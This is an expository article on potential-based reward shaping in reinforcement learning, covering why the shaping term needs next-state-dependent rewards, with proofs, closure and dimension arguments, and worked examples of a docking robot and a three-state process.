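# Why potential-based reward shaping needs reward functions that depend on the next state

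## Reward functions, their inputs and potential-based shaping

Potential-based reward shaping adds guidance to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* determines how much the agent receives at each step. The reward that matters often comes late. For example, a robot may receive nothing until it reaches its charging dock, so it has no sign along the way that it is getting closer. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *shaping*. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 built up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple acts.

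Extra rewards can also make the agent learn unintended behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account to warn that the problem is not contrived.

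*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of extra reward that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to a next state s', it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where γ is a discount factor. This extra reward depends on both s and s', but many reward functions do not take the next state as an input.

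### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the discount factor γ, the reward function R and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to next state s'.

Suppose a robot has to get back to its dock. It can be in the hall, the doorway or the dock, and it can drive or wait. Driving from the hall always brings it to the doorway. Driving from the doorway gets it into the dock half the time and leaves it in the doorway the other half. Waiting leaves it where it is, and once in the dock it stays there. It receives a reward of 11 on the step that takes it from the doorway into the dock and 0 on every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

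A *policy* π gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a *trajectory* of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the *return* of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return of a policy from state s. The *action-value function* Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

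Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], and V(s) = E[Q(s,a)],

where the first expectation runs over next states and the second over the policy's choice of action.

Under the policy "always drive", V(dock) = 0. V(doorway) = 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · 0.9 · V(doorway), so V(doorway) = 5.5 / 0.55 = 10, and V(hall) = 0.9 · 10 = 9. Waiting for one step before driving gives Q(hall, wait) = 0.9 · 9 = 8.1 and Q(doorway, wait) = 0.9 · 10 = 9. Driving is better in both places, so "always drive" is an *optimal policy*, one with the highest expected return.

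### What a reward function may depend on

The robot's reward depends on where a step ends. If it depended only on the current state and the action, the robot would get the same reward for driving from the doorway whether it reached the dock or missed. A reward function's *reward signature* is the list of inputs it may depend on, and four signatures matter here.

| Name | Form | What fixes the reward |
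|---|---|---|
| State reward | R(s) | the state the agent is leaving |
| Arrival-state reward | R(s') | the state the agent enters |
| State-action reward | R(s,a) | the state the agent is leaving and its action there |
| Transition reward | R(s,a,s') | the state, the action and the next state |

Reward functions of the state, of the state and action, and of the full transition (state, action and next state) are all in common use, and authors rarely discuss the choice at length. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, defines reward on state-action pairs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) uses transition rewards and notes in a footnote that other authors often use functions of the state, or of the state and action, instead. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical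 Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019) presents all three forms, then mainly uses transition rewards.

That tutorial describes a state reward as the reward "obtained in states", which leaves open whether the agent collects it on leaving a state or on entering one. Suppose the doorway carries a reward of 1 and the robot goes from the hall to the doorway to the dock. If it collects on entering, the reward comes on the first step and counts in full. If it collects on leaving, the reward comes one step later and counts 0.9. In general, over an infinite trajectory,

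(return when collecting on leaving) = R(s₀) + γ · (return when collecting on entering).

The two conventions therefore rank policies in the same order from a given starting state, which is probably why so few authors say which one they mean. But they are different functions of a transition, and the difference matters once someone adds a term with one part that depends on s and another that depends on s'.

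### The shaping term

*Potential-based shaping* replaces a reward R with

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. In this comparison, the shaping term is the discounted change in height from one state to the next, and it does not include the action.

Suppose the robot's designer sets Φ(hall) = 2, Φ(doorway) = 6 and Φ(dock) = 0. The zero at the dock follows the convention of Skalse and colleagues for states where the task is over.

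| Step | R | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall to hall | 0 | 0.9 · 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| hall to doorway | 0 | 0.9 · 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| doorway to doorway | 0 | 0.9 · 6 − 6 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| doorway to dock | 11 | 0.9 · 0 − 6 = −6 | 5 |
| dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now receives a reward for reaching the doorway, well before it docks, and a small penalty for standing still. Docking earns less than before because the shaping term subtracts the doorway's potential when the robot leaves.

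### The telescoping sum

Over a whole trajectory almost all of the added reward cancels. Written out with its discounts, the shaping over T steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

Multiplying out the second bracket gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last part removes the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket. The third bracket removes γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and so on down the line. Two terms survive:

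γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The discount factor in the shaping term must be the same γ as in the return, or neighbouring terms would not cancel. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as it is when there are finitely many states, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Over an infinite horizon, shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀).

The robot example confirms this. If the robot drives to the doorway, misses the dock once and then docks, the shaping adds 3.4 + 0.9 · (−0.6) + 0.81 · (−6) = −2. If it first waits in the hall, then drives to the doorway and docks without a miss, the shaping adds −0.2 + 0.9 · 3.4 + 0.81 · (−6) = −2. Both totals equal the negative of the hall's potential.

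Policies don't affect the starting state, so the shift is the same for all of them, even when the starting state is random and the shift is the average of −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore preserves the whole *policy ordering*, the ranking of all policies by expected return, and not only which policies are optimal.

Potential-based shaping guarantees that no policy can raise its total by looping, but single steps around a cycle can still bring positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods. Wiewiora's statement that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping can mislead, because with discounting even a complete cycle can bring a positive total shaping reward. If the hall has a potential of −2 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step of waiting there brings 0.9 · (−2) + 2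 = 0.2. A robot that waits forever collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 in shaping reward. Every other infinite trajectory from the hall also collects 2, so waiting brings the robot no more shaping reward than driving.

### The effect on values

The same cancellation gives the shaped value functions. From state s, whatever the first action, every infinite trajectory has its return shifted by −Φ(s). Taking expectations, for any policy,

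V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Klassen derives the result for optimal policies from the Bellman equation instead, following the 1999 paper. The optimal action-value function Q* satisfies

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γ max Q*(s',a')],

where the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the expectation and take it away again:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

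The first three terms on the right are the shaped reward R', so Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) is the shaped problem's optimal action-value function.

Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it shifts all the action values equally and doesn't change which action is best. In the hall, the values of driving and waiting fall from 9 and 8.1 to 7 and 6.1; in the doorway, they fall from 10 and 9 to 4 and 3. The gaps of 0.9 and 1 are unchanged. *Reward Shaping* adds that a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount with or without shaping, so a policy that is nearly optimal in one problem is nearly optimal in the other.

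Whether shaping makes a problem easier to learn depends on the choice of potential. Klassen notes that if Φ equals the optimal value function, the shaped optimal values are zero everywhere. For the robot, these potentials are 9, 10 and 0. Waiting then gives an immediate reward of −0.9 in the hall and −1 in the doorway, while driving gives zero on average, so the best action is the one with the higher expected immediate reward. A designer who knew the optimal values would have no need for learning, so in practice people use a rough estimate. For a grid in which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, the 1999 experiments used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

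### The theorem of 1999

The argument so far is one half of the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The other half says that nothing else is safe in general. An appendix to *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates both halves for an added term F(s,a,s'):

- **Sufficiency.** If F has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, every policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it, whatever the reward and the dynamics.
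- **Necessity.** If F does not have that form, there are some dynamics and some reward for which no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it.

With γ = 1 the theorem needs extra conditions, chiefly an end state that the agent is certain to reach under any policy.

By the necessity half of the theorem, any shaping term that is not potential-based does damage in some problem, but not necessarily in every problem. Suppose the designer replaces the potential with a bonus of 2 for every step that ends in the doorway. A robot that waits there for ever collects 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Trying for the dock, and going back to waiting after a miss, is worth only 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (2 + 0.9 · 20) = 15.5, so the best policy is now never to dock. A bonus of 1 does no harm in this problem, because waiting for ever is worth 10 and always driving is worth about 10.9. But if the reward for docking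 drops from 11 to anything below 10, the same bonus of 1 makes waiting for ever the best policy.

The original proof that only potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that a weaker assumption is enough. They suppose the designer has a list of transitions that might be possible, such as moves between neighbouring squares of a grid whose walls are still uncertain. Their condition is that, for any two possible successors of a state, the agent can choose between them by taking different actions in some environment the list allows. Bounded potential-based shaping is then still the only bounded additive term that preserves optimal policies in every environment the list allows. The proof uses a converse of the telescoping sum. If a bounded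 term has the same discounted total on all infinite trajectories from any given starting state, it must be potential-based. Any other bounded term gives two trajectories from the same state different totals, and with a suitable reward that difference changes which policy is optimal.

According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a result similar to the sufficiency half in 1975, under the name "transformation method". Porteus's paper, *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, was about converting a decision process into an equivalent one that might be easier to solve.

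Klassen's slides present the 1999 setting with both the original reward and the shaping term as functions of (s,a,s'), so their sum is also a function of (s,a,s'). If the original reward has the form R(s), R(s') or R(s,a), the sum may not keep that form, so a designer must first check whether the form can express the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

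## Checking whether a shaping term fits a reward's inputs

Suppose a reward function R(s, a) takes only the current state and the action as inputs, and a designer wants to add the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to it. The new reward R'(s, a) would have to equal R(s, a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Subtracting R(s, a) from both sides shows that the shaping term would have to equal R'(s, a) − R(s, a), which depends only on s and a. The sum can therefore be written as a function of s and a exactly when the shaping term can, whatever R is.

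Very few potential-based shaping terms fit a reward function that doesn't take the next state as an input. If the discount factor is above 0 and any state can follow any other, the potential has to be constant, and a constant potential gives the agent no guidance.

### The proof

Suppose some function f satisfies

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = f(s,a) for every s, a and s'.

Choose one state s and one action a, and compare two next states, x and y. The right-hand side is the same number for both, so

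γΦ(x) − Φ(s) = γΦ(y) − Φ(s).

Cancelling Φ(s) and dividing by γ gives Φ(x) = Φ(y). This holds for any x and y, so Φ has the same value c in every state. Therefore f(s,a) = γc − c = (γ − 1)c.

The proof for state-action rewards also covers state rewards, because R(s) is a state-action reward with the same value for every action. For an arrival-state reward, the equation becomes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = g(s'). Fixing s' and comparing two current states x and y gives −Φ(x) = −Φ(y), so the potential is again constant.

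Dividing by γ requires a discount factor above 0. With γ = 0, the shaping term is −Φ(s), which is a state reward, but the agent then counts only its immediate reward, so hints about later rewards don't help it. The proof also compares every pair of next states, including pairs that the dynamics may rule out, so a designer who knows the dynamics can sometimes fit a non-constant potential.

Jenner and colleagues discuss two more general kinds of potential, and neither avoids the problem. The first changes over time, which makes the shaping term γΦ(s',t+1) − Φ(s,t). If the reward may depend on the time but not on the next state, the same comparison of x and y shows that the potential is equal across states at every time after the start. The shaping term then depends only on the time from the second step on. On the first step it can also vary with the starting state, which the agent does not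 choose. The second kind of potential depends on the action as well as the state. Its shaping term, γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), contains the next action as well as the next state, so it needs more inputs than the original term.

### What remains of shaping

Skalse and colleagues describe shaping under a narrower signature as "restricted, but not eliminated", and give a constant potential as an example of what remains. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state lowers every reward by 1. Over an infinite trajectory, this adds up to −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, which is the negative of the starting state's potential, consistent with the telescoping sum. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding c to every reward is the same as adding c/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every state therefore adds 2 to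 every reward.

When γ = 1, the constant (γ − 1)c is zero, so shaping within these signatures changes nothing. Adding a non-zero constant would be unsafe in this case. If an undiscounted task never ends, the constant makes the values diverge, as Gleave and colleagues note. If the task ends, a bonus of 1 per step adds 5 to a five-step route but only 3 to a three-step route, so it can give the longer route a higher return.

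When γ is below 1, the potential at the end of a task also matters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats the usual condition for tasks of finite length that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. A constant potential that meets this condition is zero everywhere.

The docking robot shows why the condition matters. Suppose it receives an extra 2 on every step, but only until it docks. At the doorway, waiting forever is worth 2 / 0.1 = 20, while always driving is worth 7.5 / 0.55 ≈ 13.6, so the robot does better by never docking. If the extra 2 continues in the dock, every policy gains 20 and driving remains best. A designer who adds a constant therefore has to keep adding it after the task is done.

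### A three-state example

Suppose there are three states (A, B and C), the discount factor is 0.9, and the designer sets Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(C) = 10. The shaping term then has nine values.

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| From B | −5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| From C | −10 | −5.5 | −1 |

A state reward allows one number per row. From A, the shaping term is 0, 4.5 or 9 depending on where the agent ends up, so no single number can match it. A state-action reward allows one number per row for each action, which does not help if the same action might lead to any of the three states. An arrival-state reward allows one number per column, which cannot match the column for A because it contains 0, −5 and −10.

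There is no good approximation either. The best single number for the first row is 4.5, which is wrong by 4.5 at both ends. Every row has the same spread, γ times the difference between the highest and lowest potentials, which is 9 here, so any state or state-action reward is wrong by at least 4.5 somewhere in every row. The columns have a spread of 10, so an arrival-state reward is wrong by at least 5 somewhere in every column. Dividing all the potentials by ten would reduce both these errors and the guidance to a tenth.

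### Why other bonuses are unsafe

A bonus of the form f(s) or f(s,a), such as f(s) = Φ(s), fits the reward's signature, but it is potential-based only if it is constant. By the 1999 theorem, every non-constant bonus of this form therefore changes the optimal policy in some task, and such tasks are easy to build.

A bonus that varies with the action can change which action is best. Suppose that in some state the bonus is 3 for action a and 1 for action b, and the true reward is 0 for a and 1 for b. Both actions lead to the same next state, so the choice between them has no later effect. Without the bonus, b is better by 1. With it, a's total is 3 and b's is 2, so a is better by 1. The same reversal occurs for any gap δ between the two bonuses, however small, if the true reward is δ/2 higher for b. Any other actions in that state can be given a true reward low enough to rule them out.

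Jenner and colleagues use a similar argument with a true reward of zero. Every policy is then optimal until the bonus breaks the tie, which is enough to prove that a safe term cannot depend on the action. With a true reward of half the gap, the bonus reverses the ranking of policies instead of only breaking a tie.

This can happen in ordinary tasks. In an example from Klassen's slides, each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so taking one after the other earns a total of 1 and returns the agent to where it was. Without discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

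Suppose the **bonus depends only on the state** and equals the potential from the three-state example, so the agent receives an extra 5 for each step that starts in B and an extra 10 for each step that starts in C. The agent begins in B, where it can stay or move to C, and it can never leave C. The true reward is 2 in B and 0 in C. The returns are as follows.

| | Stay in B for ever | Move to C at once |
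|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 2 / 0.1 = 20 | 2 |
| With the bonus f(s) = Φ(s) | 7 / 0.1 = 70 | 7 + 0.9 · 10 / 0.1 = 97 |
| With the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 20 − 0.5 / 0.1 = 15 | 2 + 4 − 0.9 · 1 / 0.1 = −3 |

The bonus makes moving to C the better choice. The shaping term uses the same potentials but lowers both returns by 5, the potential of B, so the return from staying is still 18 higher than the return from moving.

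In the general version, two states have bonuses that differ by δ, and the state with the smaller bonus has an extra true reward of δ/2. The agent starts in one of the two states and can stay there or move to the other for good. It does best in the state with the smaller bonus until the bonuses are added, which makes the other state better. This holds whether the agent collects the reward on leaving a state or on entering it. When γ = 1, the agent can instead choose which of the two states to pass through once before the task ends.

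These two constructions cover every case, because a non-constant f(s,a) either differs between two actions in some state or depends on the state alone.

The choice between staying and moving comes from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which studies how to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. In its model, a person has lasting preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, and each task adds its own reward, such as one for parking in a given space. Both are functions of the state the agent enters. Amin and colleagues prove that two sets of lasting preferences lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Their proof, like that of Jenner and colleagues, first makes all policies equally optimal and then breaks the tie.

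If the largest and smallest values of the bonus differ by w, a policy that is optimal with the bonus loses at most w/(1 − γ) of true return, because the bonus cannot change the difference between two policies' returns by more than that. In the example with B and C, w is 5 and the limit is 50, while the actual loss is 18. A small bonus can therefore change which policy is best only if the new policy's true return is nearly as high. But with γ = 0.99 the limit is 100 times w, so a bonus that is small compared with a single reward can still cause a large loss.

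### When the designer knows the true reward

The constructions above choose both the true reward and the dynamics, but a designer may know the true reward and be unsure only about the dynamics. For this case, Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards that each depend on a single state have the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A bonus f is then safe only if R + f = αR + c for some α above 0, so f must equal (α − 1)R + c. Apart from the constant, the bonus must be a multiple of the reward the agent already receives, so it cannot mark progress towards a later reward.

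The proof uses a lottery to separate rewards that agree on the best and worst states. Suppose the true reward for entering A, B and C is 0, 5 and 10, and the designer adds a bonus of 10 for C. In every state, the agent can either go to B for certain or take a lottery that leads to C with probability 0.4 and to A otherwise. The true expected rewards are 5 for B and 4 for the lottery. With the bonus, the lottery is worth 0.4 · 20 = 8 and becomes the better choice, even though the bonus doesn't change the order of the three states.

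Rescaling is safe here but not in the 2017 paper, because each task there adds its own reward. Doubling a person's concern for other drivers without also doubling the reward for parking changes the relative weight of the two.

In that setting, only a constant is left undetermined, so an observer can recover the rest of a state-based reward by watching a person's choices. Amin and colleagues set the reward of a reference state to 0 and let the person either stay in their current state or move to the reference state. If the person stays, the current state's reward plus the known task reward must be at least 0. The observer then changes the task reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. If the reward lies between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow it to an interval about 0.002 wide. No such experiment could recover a transition reward this precisely, because shaping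 it with any potential would leave the person's optimal choices in every task unchanged.

### Closure and separable rewards

A set of reward functions is *closed under shaping* if shaping any member by any potential gives another member. The set of all transition rewards is closed, but the sets of all state rewards, all arrival-state rewards and all state-action rewards are not when there are at least two states and γ is above 0.

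Rewards of the form R(s,s') are closed under potential-based shaping, because the shaping term does not contain the action and adding it gives another reward of the same form. Shaping therefore does not need the full signature (s,a,s'), but a closed set must include rewards that depend on both the current and next states.

Even R(s,s') is larger than necessary. Start with all state rewards and shape them by every potential. The results have the form

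u(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where u is any function of the state. Since u is arbitrary, it can absorb −Φ(s), and since Φ is arbitrary, γΦ(s') can be any function v(s'). The result is the set of all rewards of the form u(s) + v(s'), which are called *separable*. Shaping a separable reward only changes its two parts:

u(s) + v(s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [u(s) − Φ(s)] + [v(s') + γΦ(s')].

The rewards of the form u(s) + v(s') make up the smallest set that contains all the state rewards and is closed under potential-based shaping. Starting from arrival-state rewards gives the same set. Starting from state-action rewards gives the rewards of the form q(s,a) + v(s').

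The larger set does not let a designer express any new preferences between policies. Setting Φ = v/γ turns any separable reward into a shaped state reward:

u(s) + v(s') = [u(s) + v(s)/γ] + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The expression in square brackets is a state reward, and it ranks policies in the same order as the separable reward.

The robot's reward for docking is an example. On the steps the robot can take, a reward of 11 for docking is the same as 11 for every step that ends in the dock plus −11 for every step that starts there. The formula turns this into a state reward of −11 + 11/0.9, or about 1.22, for each step that starts in the dock, and 0 for all other steps. From the step after it arrives, a robot that stays in the dock collects a discounted total of 1.22 / 0.1 = 12.2, which is worth 11 at the step when it docks. The best policy is the same whether the designer gives the robot the whole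 reward when it docks or spreads it over its stay.

Some transition rewards are not separable. Separability requires that for any two current states s and t and any two next states x and y,

R(s,x) − R(s,y) − R(t,x) + R(t,y) = 0.

The three-state table passes this test. With A and B as the current states and B and C as the next states, the expression is 4.5 − 9 + 0.5 + 4 = 0. A reward of 1 for moving from A to C and 0 for every other move fails, because the same four entries give 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Shaping adds zero to this expression, so no potential can make that reward separable. A designer who wants to reward or penalise a particular move, rather than the states it connects, needs at least R(s,s').

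### How many numbers each form needs

The *dimension* of one of these sets is the number of values a designer must choose to specify one of its members. A state reward needs one value for each state, so its dimension is |S|, the number of states. A separable reward has |S| values for u and |S| for v, but adding a constant to every value of u and subtracting it from every value of v leaves the reward unchanged, so the dimension is 2|S| − 1. The dimensions are as follows, where |A| is the number of actions.

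| Form | Closed under shaping? | Dimension | 3 states, 2 actions | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) or R(s') | No | \|S\| | 3 | 100 |
| R(s,a) | No | \|S\|\|A\| | 6 | 400 |
| u(s) + v(s') | Yes | 2\|S\| − 1 | 5 | 199 |
| q(s,a) + v(s') | Yes | \|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| − 1 | 8 | 499 |
| R(s,s') | Yes | \|S\|² | 9 | 10,000 |
| R(s,a,s') | Yes | \|S\|²\|A\| | 18 | 40,000 |

For 100 states and 4 actions, closure under potential-based shaping adds only 99 values to a state-action reward, while moving to the full transition signature adds 39,600.

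When γ < 1, the shaping terms form a space of dimension |S|, because different potentials always give different terms. If two potentials gave the same term, their difference D would satisfy γD(s') = D(s) for all s and s'. Setting s' = s gives γD(s) = D(s), so D is zero. Jenner and colleagues show that this also holds when only some transitions are possible, as long as every state lies on a loop. Following a loop of k steps from s back to s gives D(s) = γᵏD(s), so D is again zero.

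Of these |S| dimensions, only the one containing the constant shaping terms fits a state or state-action reward. With 100 states, that is one dimension out of 100. If γ = 1, adding a constant to the potential no longer changes the shaping term, so the shaping terms have only 99 dimensions, and none of them fits. The separable rewards still have 199 dimensions.

This holds for a fixed set of states. Skalse and colleagues point out that a task with transition rewards has an equivalent task with a narrower signature and some extra states, so the choice of signature usually makes little difference to someone modelling a task. For example, a designer could replace A, B and C with nine states that record both the previous position and the current one. The shaping term would then be a single number for each new state the agent enters. This is compatible with the proof because most transitions between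 the new states are impossible. A state that records a move from A to B can lead only to one that records a move from B. Skalse and colleagues add that the equivalence may fail when someone is learning a reward from data, because the data may not include the extra states.

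## When known dynamics let a narrower reward hold the shaping term

The proof that a state-action reward can hold only a constant potential compares possible next states without using their probabilities. A designer who knows the dynamics can object that this is stricter than necessary, because the agent maximises expected return, which depends only on the average reward over next states. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make this point in a remark on the 1999 theorem, writing that for a fixed decision process, a reward that depends on the next state "adds no generality".

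### Averaging over next states

The objection is correct. Take any transition reward R and define

r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')],

where S' is a next state drawn with the probabilities P(s'|s,a). The expected return is a sum of terms γᵗE[R(s_t,a_t,s_(t+1))]. In each term, one can first average over the next state with s_t and a_t held fixed, which gives r(s_t,a_t), and then average over s_t and a_t. The reward has no effect on how often a given policy reaches each state and action, so replacing R by r leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. It leaves all the action values unchanged too.

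For the shaping term, this gives

f(s,a) = γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s),

which depends only on the state and the action and preserves the policy ordering for any potential.

Skalse and colleagues call a change to a reward *S'-redistribution* if it keeps r(s,a) the same for every state and action. Averaging over next states is the S'-redistribution that removes the reward's dependence on s'. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the theorem that, in a fixed environment, the only changes that preserve the policy ordering are S'-redistribution, potential-based shaping, positive scaling and combinations of these.

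The weakness of f(s,a) is that it depends on the dynamics. In the three-state example, the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 10 and γ is 0.9, so the shaping term is 4.5 for a move from A to B and 9 for a move from A to C. If an action in A leads to B or C with equal chance, the designer stores 0.5 · 4.5 + 0.5 · 9 = 6.75. If the chances are instead 0.2 and 0.8, the correct value is 0.2 · 4.5 + 0.8 · 9 = 8.1. A designer who still stores 6.75 in this second environment has added an ordinary bonus that could change the optimal policy.

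An out-of-date number can change which action is best. Suppose the agent stays in B or C forever after reaching it. In A, action a leads to B or C, and action b always leads to B. The true reward is 1 for action a and 0 for everything else, so a is better by 1. The shaping term for staying put is −0.5 per step in B and −1 in C, which gives discounted totals of −5 and −10.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
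|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| Equal chances, 6.75 stored for a | 1 + 6.75 − 0.9 · 7.5 = 1 | 4.5 − 0.9 · 5 = 0 |
| Chances 0.2 and 0.8, 6.75 still stored | 1 + 6.75 − 0.9 · 9 = −0.35 | 0 |
| Chances 0.2 and 0.8, 8.1 stored | 1 + 8.1 − 0.9 · 9 = 1 | 0 |

The stored number is wrong by γ times the change in the expected next potential. If probability d in total has moved between next states whose potentials differ by at most w, the error on one step is at most γwd. Here that is 0.9 · 5 · 0.3 = 1.35, which is larger than the advantage of a over b. A designer whose model of the dynamics is slightly wrong can still use the averaged term if the potential has a small range and the best action has a large advantage. But if the agent keeps returning to the same state, the error recurs and can total as much as γwd/(1 − γ).

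Transition rewards have no such limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that two transition rewards can have the same averages in one environment and unrelated averages in another, for every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed. For example, a reward of 18 for moving from A to B and −4.5 for moving from A to C averages 6.75 when the chances are equal, just as the shaping term does. When the chances are 0.2 and 0.8, this reward averages 0, while the shaping term averages 8.1. Other pairs of numbers that average 6.75 at equal chances could give any average at 0.2 and 0.8.

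### What averaging changes in the same environment

Averaging the shaping term over next states changes the returns of individual trajectories, even if the dynamics never change. The original term shifts the return of every infinite trajectory from A by −Φ(A), which is 0. With the average, 6.75, stored for action a, a trajectory that goes to B and stays there gains 6.75 − 0.9 · 5 = 2.25, while one that goes to C loses 2.25. When B and C are equally likely, these changes cancel on average, so no policy's expected return changes.

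However, the averaged term can change the ranking of the two trajectories. If the true return is 2 through C and 0 through B, the averaged term turns these into −0.25 and 2.25, so someone who judges recorded trajectories by their total reward would prefer the worse one. Because it shifts the two returns by different amounts, the averaged term also adds noise to the sampled returns that some algorithms use to estimate values. The original shaping term does not add this noise because it shifts all trajectories from a state equally.

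The spread of returns matters to anyone who cares about risk. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) includes a worked example of a shop that can hold two units of a product. The shop starts empty and has two selling periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and a unit left at the end is worth 1. In each period customers want zero, one or two units, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

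If the empty shop orders two units, its profit in that period is 8, 0 or −8, depending on whether it sells two, one or none, with an average of 0. Replacing each reward with its average doesn't change which ordering policy maximizes expected profit. But if the owner wants to maximize the chance of making at least 7.5 in total, the highest possible chance is 0.6875 with the real rewards and appears to be only 0.25 with the averaged ones. Ma and Yu conclude that the averaged reward is unsuitable when the objective depends on the distribution of returns. For methods that need a reward on states, they enlarge the states so that each one records a whole transition.

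### Deterministic dynamics

If each action in each state leads to exactly one next state, T(s,a), there is nothing to average. The shaping term is

γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s),

which is a state-action reward for any potential. It has the same value as the original term on every step that can happen, so the returns of individual trajectories keep their ranking as well. Skalse and colleagues describe this as the extreme case, in which a state-action reward permits all potential-based shaping.

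The stored numbers are still specific to one environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows this with a small undiscounted example. An agent in state S can take action a to reach state A or action b to reach state B. It then returns to S, earning 1 if it came from A and −1 if it came from B. The potentials are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, so shaping moves each reward one step earlier. The agent now gets 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b and nothing for returning.

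If the two actions swap destinations, a state-action reward still assigns 1 to action a, so the agent keeps choosing it and loses 1 in true reward on every round trip through B. A transition reward with the same potentials would assign −1 to the move from S to B, whichever action led there, so the agent would switch to b.

### When the designer knows only which transitions are possible

Many designers know which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities. In a grid, for instance, they may know that an agent can only move to neighbouring squares. This is enough to determine whether a narrower reward can match the shaping term on every possible transition. If it can, that reward remains correct however the probabilities change, as long as no new transition becomes possible.

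The general proof's comparison of next states still works, but only for next states that can follow the same inputs. This comparison gives one condition for each form of reward.

| Form | The potential must be equal across |
|---|---|
| R(s,a) | all possible next states of each state and action |
| R(s) | all possible next states of each state, whatever the action |
| R(s') | all possible previous states of each state |

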